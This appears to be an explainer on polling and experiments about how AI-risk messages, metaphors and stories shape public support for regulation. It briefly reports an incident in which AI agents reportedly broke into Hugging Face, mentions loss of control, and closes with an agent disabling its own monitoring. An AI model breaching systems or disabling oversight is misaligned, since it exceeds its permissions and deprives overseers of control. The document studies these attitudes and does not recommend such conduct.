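| Quinnipiac University Poll | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% yes, 9% no |
| MediaPost | Should a bipartisan government agency regulate AI? | 74% yes |
| Navigator Research | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |
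| Rutgers | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Fox News | Should the US coordinate with other countries on AI, or act independently? | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |

The question with the most support, at 91%, uses the metaphor of a guardrail. Almost any rule could count as a guardrail, from a ban on certain systems to a warning label, so people who want very different things can all say yes. The Rutgers question mentions something people might lose, and far fewer chose strict rules. The two questions ask about different things, so wording alone can't explain the 32-point gap, but quoting only the 91% overstates how much people agree.

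The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents.

### Little room to rise

When support is this high, a metaphor can't raise it much. Suppose a text moved everyone's opinion by a tenth of a standard deviation, about the average effect of political metaphors. If opinions follow a bell curve, support would rise from 50% to 54%, but only from 86% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller change, researchers would need over 4,000 people to read each version.

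Metaphors have more room to raise support on questions that divide the public. Americans are evenly split on coordinating with other countries. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them only to slow down. A metaphor might also make people care more about a policy they already support. Navigator Research found growing demand for the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though AI still ranks behind issues such as inflation. Metaphors could also lower support, which is already high, if people came to see AI as a loyal servant or a saint.

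Much of this support predates the incidents of summer 2026. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) lists an August 2023 survey in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March 2026 that 74% of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The University of Maryland found 84% and 83% support for two AI policies in 2024, and those figures have changed by only a few points since. The largest recent rise in general support was six points, which Navigator found between December 2025 and October 2026.

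None of these polls can show which articles, films or conversations produced the opinions. People had many reasons to want regulation that involved no metaphor, including distrust of the companies that build AI. In the September Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports distrust of big technology companies in both parties.

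Surveys that measure views on both risk and regulation have the same problem. The Sentience Institute found that people who see more risk in AI, and people who trust the government more, tend to favour regulation.

Ingvild Bode and colleagues studied stories more directly. In 2022 and 2023, they surveyed people in France, India, Japan and the United States about narratives of AI weapons and about regulating such weapons. Narratives from English-language popular culture were shared across the four countries, with some variation, and India and Japan also had distinctive ones. Respondents mostly supported regulation, although many knew little about the technology. Support is therefore unlikely to depend on one particular Hollywood story, but a survey at a single point in time can't establish whether the stories affected it.

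### Fear, hope and single victims

Experiments can link a text to a change in opinion. The table shows how the texts differed in the main experiments on AI messages, excluding experiments on the Pandora's box frame.

| What people read | Participants | What differed | Did researchers measure support for regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fearful, hopeful or mixed article | 1,200 | Tone and content | Yes |
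| A story about one victim, or one with statistics | 1,794 | Content | No |
| Headlines about extinction, present harms or benefits | 10,800 | Content | In one of three studies, but the article gives no result |
| Media messages from different sources | A representative US sample | Content and messenger | Yes |
| Messages that call AI an echo or an amplifier, among others | 7,867 | Metaphor and content together | Yes, but the published graphs omit it |

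Only the last set was designed to test metaphors, and none of the five was designed to compare descriptions of AI as a servant, rebel, god, saint or criminal.

In the first experiment, 1,200 Americans were split between a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that powerful future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk to humanity's existence as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

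All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did. People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear.

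This suggests that frightening people isn't the only way to win support for a regulator, and may not be the best. It also leads to the prediction that a text describing AI as a demon might increase support for a pause more than for an agency that inspects AI systems, because the only remedy for a demon is not to summon it. However, the experiment had only one article per tone, and the articles differed in how they discussed solutions as well as in tone. The researcher also ran many tests without firm hypotheses, so the finer differences need replication.

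In another experiment, negative messages about AI's effects on the environment increased support for regulation, while positive ones reduced it. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, also varied both the message and its source in a preregistered experiment. Their messages covered racial bias, automation at work and the social effects of chatbots. The abstract gives no results, but the design separates the effect of the message from that of its source. Most real warnings combine the two, as when a warning from Geoffrey Hinton carries both his argument and his reputation.

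*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story increased concern, and the ones about a single victim increased it slightly more (a difference of 0.06 points, p = 0.016).

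Participants found the stories about single victims more vivid, and their vividness ratings statistically accounted for the difference. This is some reason to think a vivid metaphor could also raise concern. But participants weren't randomly assigned to find a story vivid, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The post recommends "compelling analogies", which the experiment didn't test. The experiment also measured concern, not support for any law.

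### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think dramatic stories about AI do harm even when they succeed, because people who worry about extinction may stop worrying about biased software or lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a well-known version of this view, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

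*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject, which was either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style constant, so the experiments varied the subject of the news and did not test the effect of metaphor.

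Reading five headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The results for immediate harms were mixed, but they don't show that existential headlines distract people from those harms. In the first study, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The second study provided the best evidence for the critics. People who saw the existential headlines rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third study, the difference was 0.11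 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, so a frightening headline added to their existing worries without replacing them.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not fully support the conclusion in the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments are evidence against distraction in what individuals think just after reading. Critics often mean effects on government, such as which problems it funds or which experts it invites, and the experiments did not test these. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Ministers have limited time, so this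 could happen even if voters can worry about two things at once.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants whether they supported AI regulation or would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Their article focuses on perceptions of risk and doesn't include those results, so we can't tell from it whether the people who became more worried also wanted more laws.

### Metaphors designed to explain bias

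The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, did test metaphors, looking for ones that explain where bias in AI comes from. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as an "echo", because AI repeats biases that entered its data from society. It also recommends "amplification", because the wide use of AI can strengthen those biases and spread them further.

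Neither metaphor presents AI as a character. An echo has no wishes, so a reader who wants somebody to blame has to look for the source of the sound. The rebel and criminal metaphors do nearly the opposite, because they present AI as a character who can be blamed.

The report came out in 2026, but the FrameWorks Institute collected the survey data between July 2022 and March 2023, partly before ChatGPT was released. In three waves, 7,867 American adults either read one of 32 short messages or went straight to the questions. The published results compare each group's answers with those of people who read no message.

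| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75%, not significant |
| Echo, plus a passage on social power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| Amplification | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| Amplification | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57%, marginal |

The echo results are the most informative because both messages used the same metaphor, but only one had a clear effect. That message also argued that powerful people control AI and that AI echoes their interests, which suggests that the argument about power caused much of the effect. FrameWorks didn't test the same text without "echo", so the experiment can't show how much the metaphor added.

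The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the sample size. The third wave split participants among 14 messages and a group that read nothing, so each group had only about 225 people, enough to reliably detect effects of about d = 0.26 or larger. With 32 messages and several sets of questions, some results would also be statistically significant by chance.

FrameWorks also asked about policies, including independent audits and a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm. None of the graphs backing its recommendations shows a change in support for these policies. The evidence on solutions comes mainly from interviews and focus groups. Participants talked about regulation, transparency and better training for programmers, but they had just read the messages, many of which stated that society needed new policies.

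FrameWorks also recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, pointing out that it isn't conscious, describing the people involved at every stage, and using real examples to present AI as an issue of power and social justice. One example is software that sends more police to neighbourhoods where they have already made more arrests. The brief is explicitly meant to move conversations away from existential threats. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured when they read that it isn't conscious.

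This reassurance is misplaced, because a misaligned system can cause harm without being conscious. The short definition also leaves out that AI agents now work on long tasks with little supervision. FrameWorks chose its frames to explain bias, and they may do that well, but a campaigner who used them to explain loss of control could leave people less informed.

FrameWorks also worries that people who blame "bad actors" will see less need to regulate the industry. The Quinnipiac figures give some reason to doubt this. Most Americans were more worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents, and 86% still wanted safety standards for AI companies.

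### A real incident and the films it recalled

In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial while listening to show how they felt about each part. The aim was to find a "compelling narrative" for safety rules, so it matters that Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) doesn't name a client or say how many people took part.

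The first script said people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Before the second round, details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the breach, which most participants hadn't heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

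People then mentioned films and television, including *The Terminator*, *2001*, *I, Robot* and *Star Trek*. Engagious had partly prompted these comparisons, because the new script acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. The order may still matter, because *The Terminator* can make an abstract warning easier to dismiss, but after hearing about a real incident, people may use the film to make sense of what happened.

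Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, so the comparison between the rounds isn't an experiment. The second round took place weeks after the first, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too, replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is "dehumanizing".

In the first round, before the Hugging Face story, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included government testing, reports of serious incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. If these groups were typical, the rebel story may make a catastrophe seem more plausible, but it may not be why people support the rules.

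### Catastrophic or concrete messages?

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want laws that reduce catastrophic risks, but think campaigners should win support for them by talking about jobs and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people engage little with the risk of AI extinction: they avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. Films such as *The Matrix* help audiences imagine a loss of control, but can also make it seem as fictional as superhero villains. Trippenbach and colleagues also point out that few people searched online for "AI extinction" even after famous scientists and company leaders had warned about it. By contrast,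 searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news reports linked suicides to chatbots.

In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

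This is good evidence about which messages people prefer when they see several together, but it doesn't show that any of them changes what people support or do. A message about extinction could rank last and still persuade some readers, and a message about jobs could rank first because it repeats what people already believe. The focus groups are a reason for caution, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

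The messages differed more in content than in metaphor. One that came close to a metaphor began "AI was a good therapist" and ended with the user doubting what was real. It performed badly enough to lower the average for the mental health messages. This result fits poorly with the finding that stories about individual victims raise concern, although a single line may be too short to work as a story.

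Advocates of the catastrophic message can cite limited evidence that audiences take it seriously. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, the survey had no comparison group, and one of the researchers had co-written the book.

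The Quinnipiac result is stronger evidence that the public doesn't ignore the subject, since nearly three quarters of adults said they were concerned about human survival. They may not act on that concern, and Trippenbach and colleagues care most about whether people act. Their ranking also predates the incidents of 2026. If they are right that people respond to dangers that are easy to picture, then an actual case of an agent breaking into a company should make a catastrophic warning more effective, as it did in the Engagious groups.

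The two sides therefore disagree less about psychology than they seem to. An abstract message about extinction seems to be a poor way to start a conversation with most people. But concern about extinction doesn't seem to displace other worries, so a campaign can start with jobs or a recent incident and then move on to extinction.

A campaign that never raises the larger danger could win laws that don't address it. Parents worried about companion chatbots may demand age checks, and workers may demand retraining or protection from dismissal. Those could be good policies, but none of them would stop an AI agent from disabling its own monitoring.
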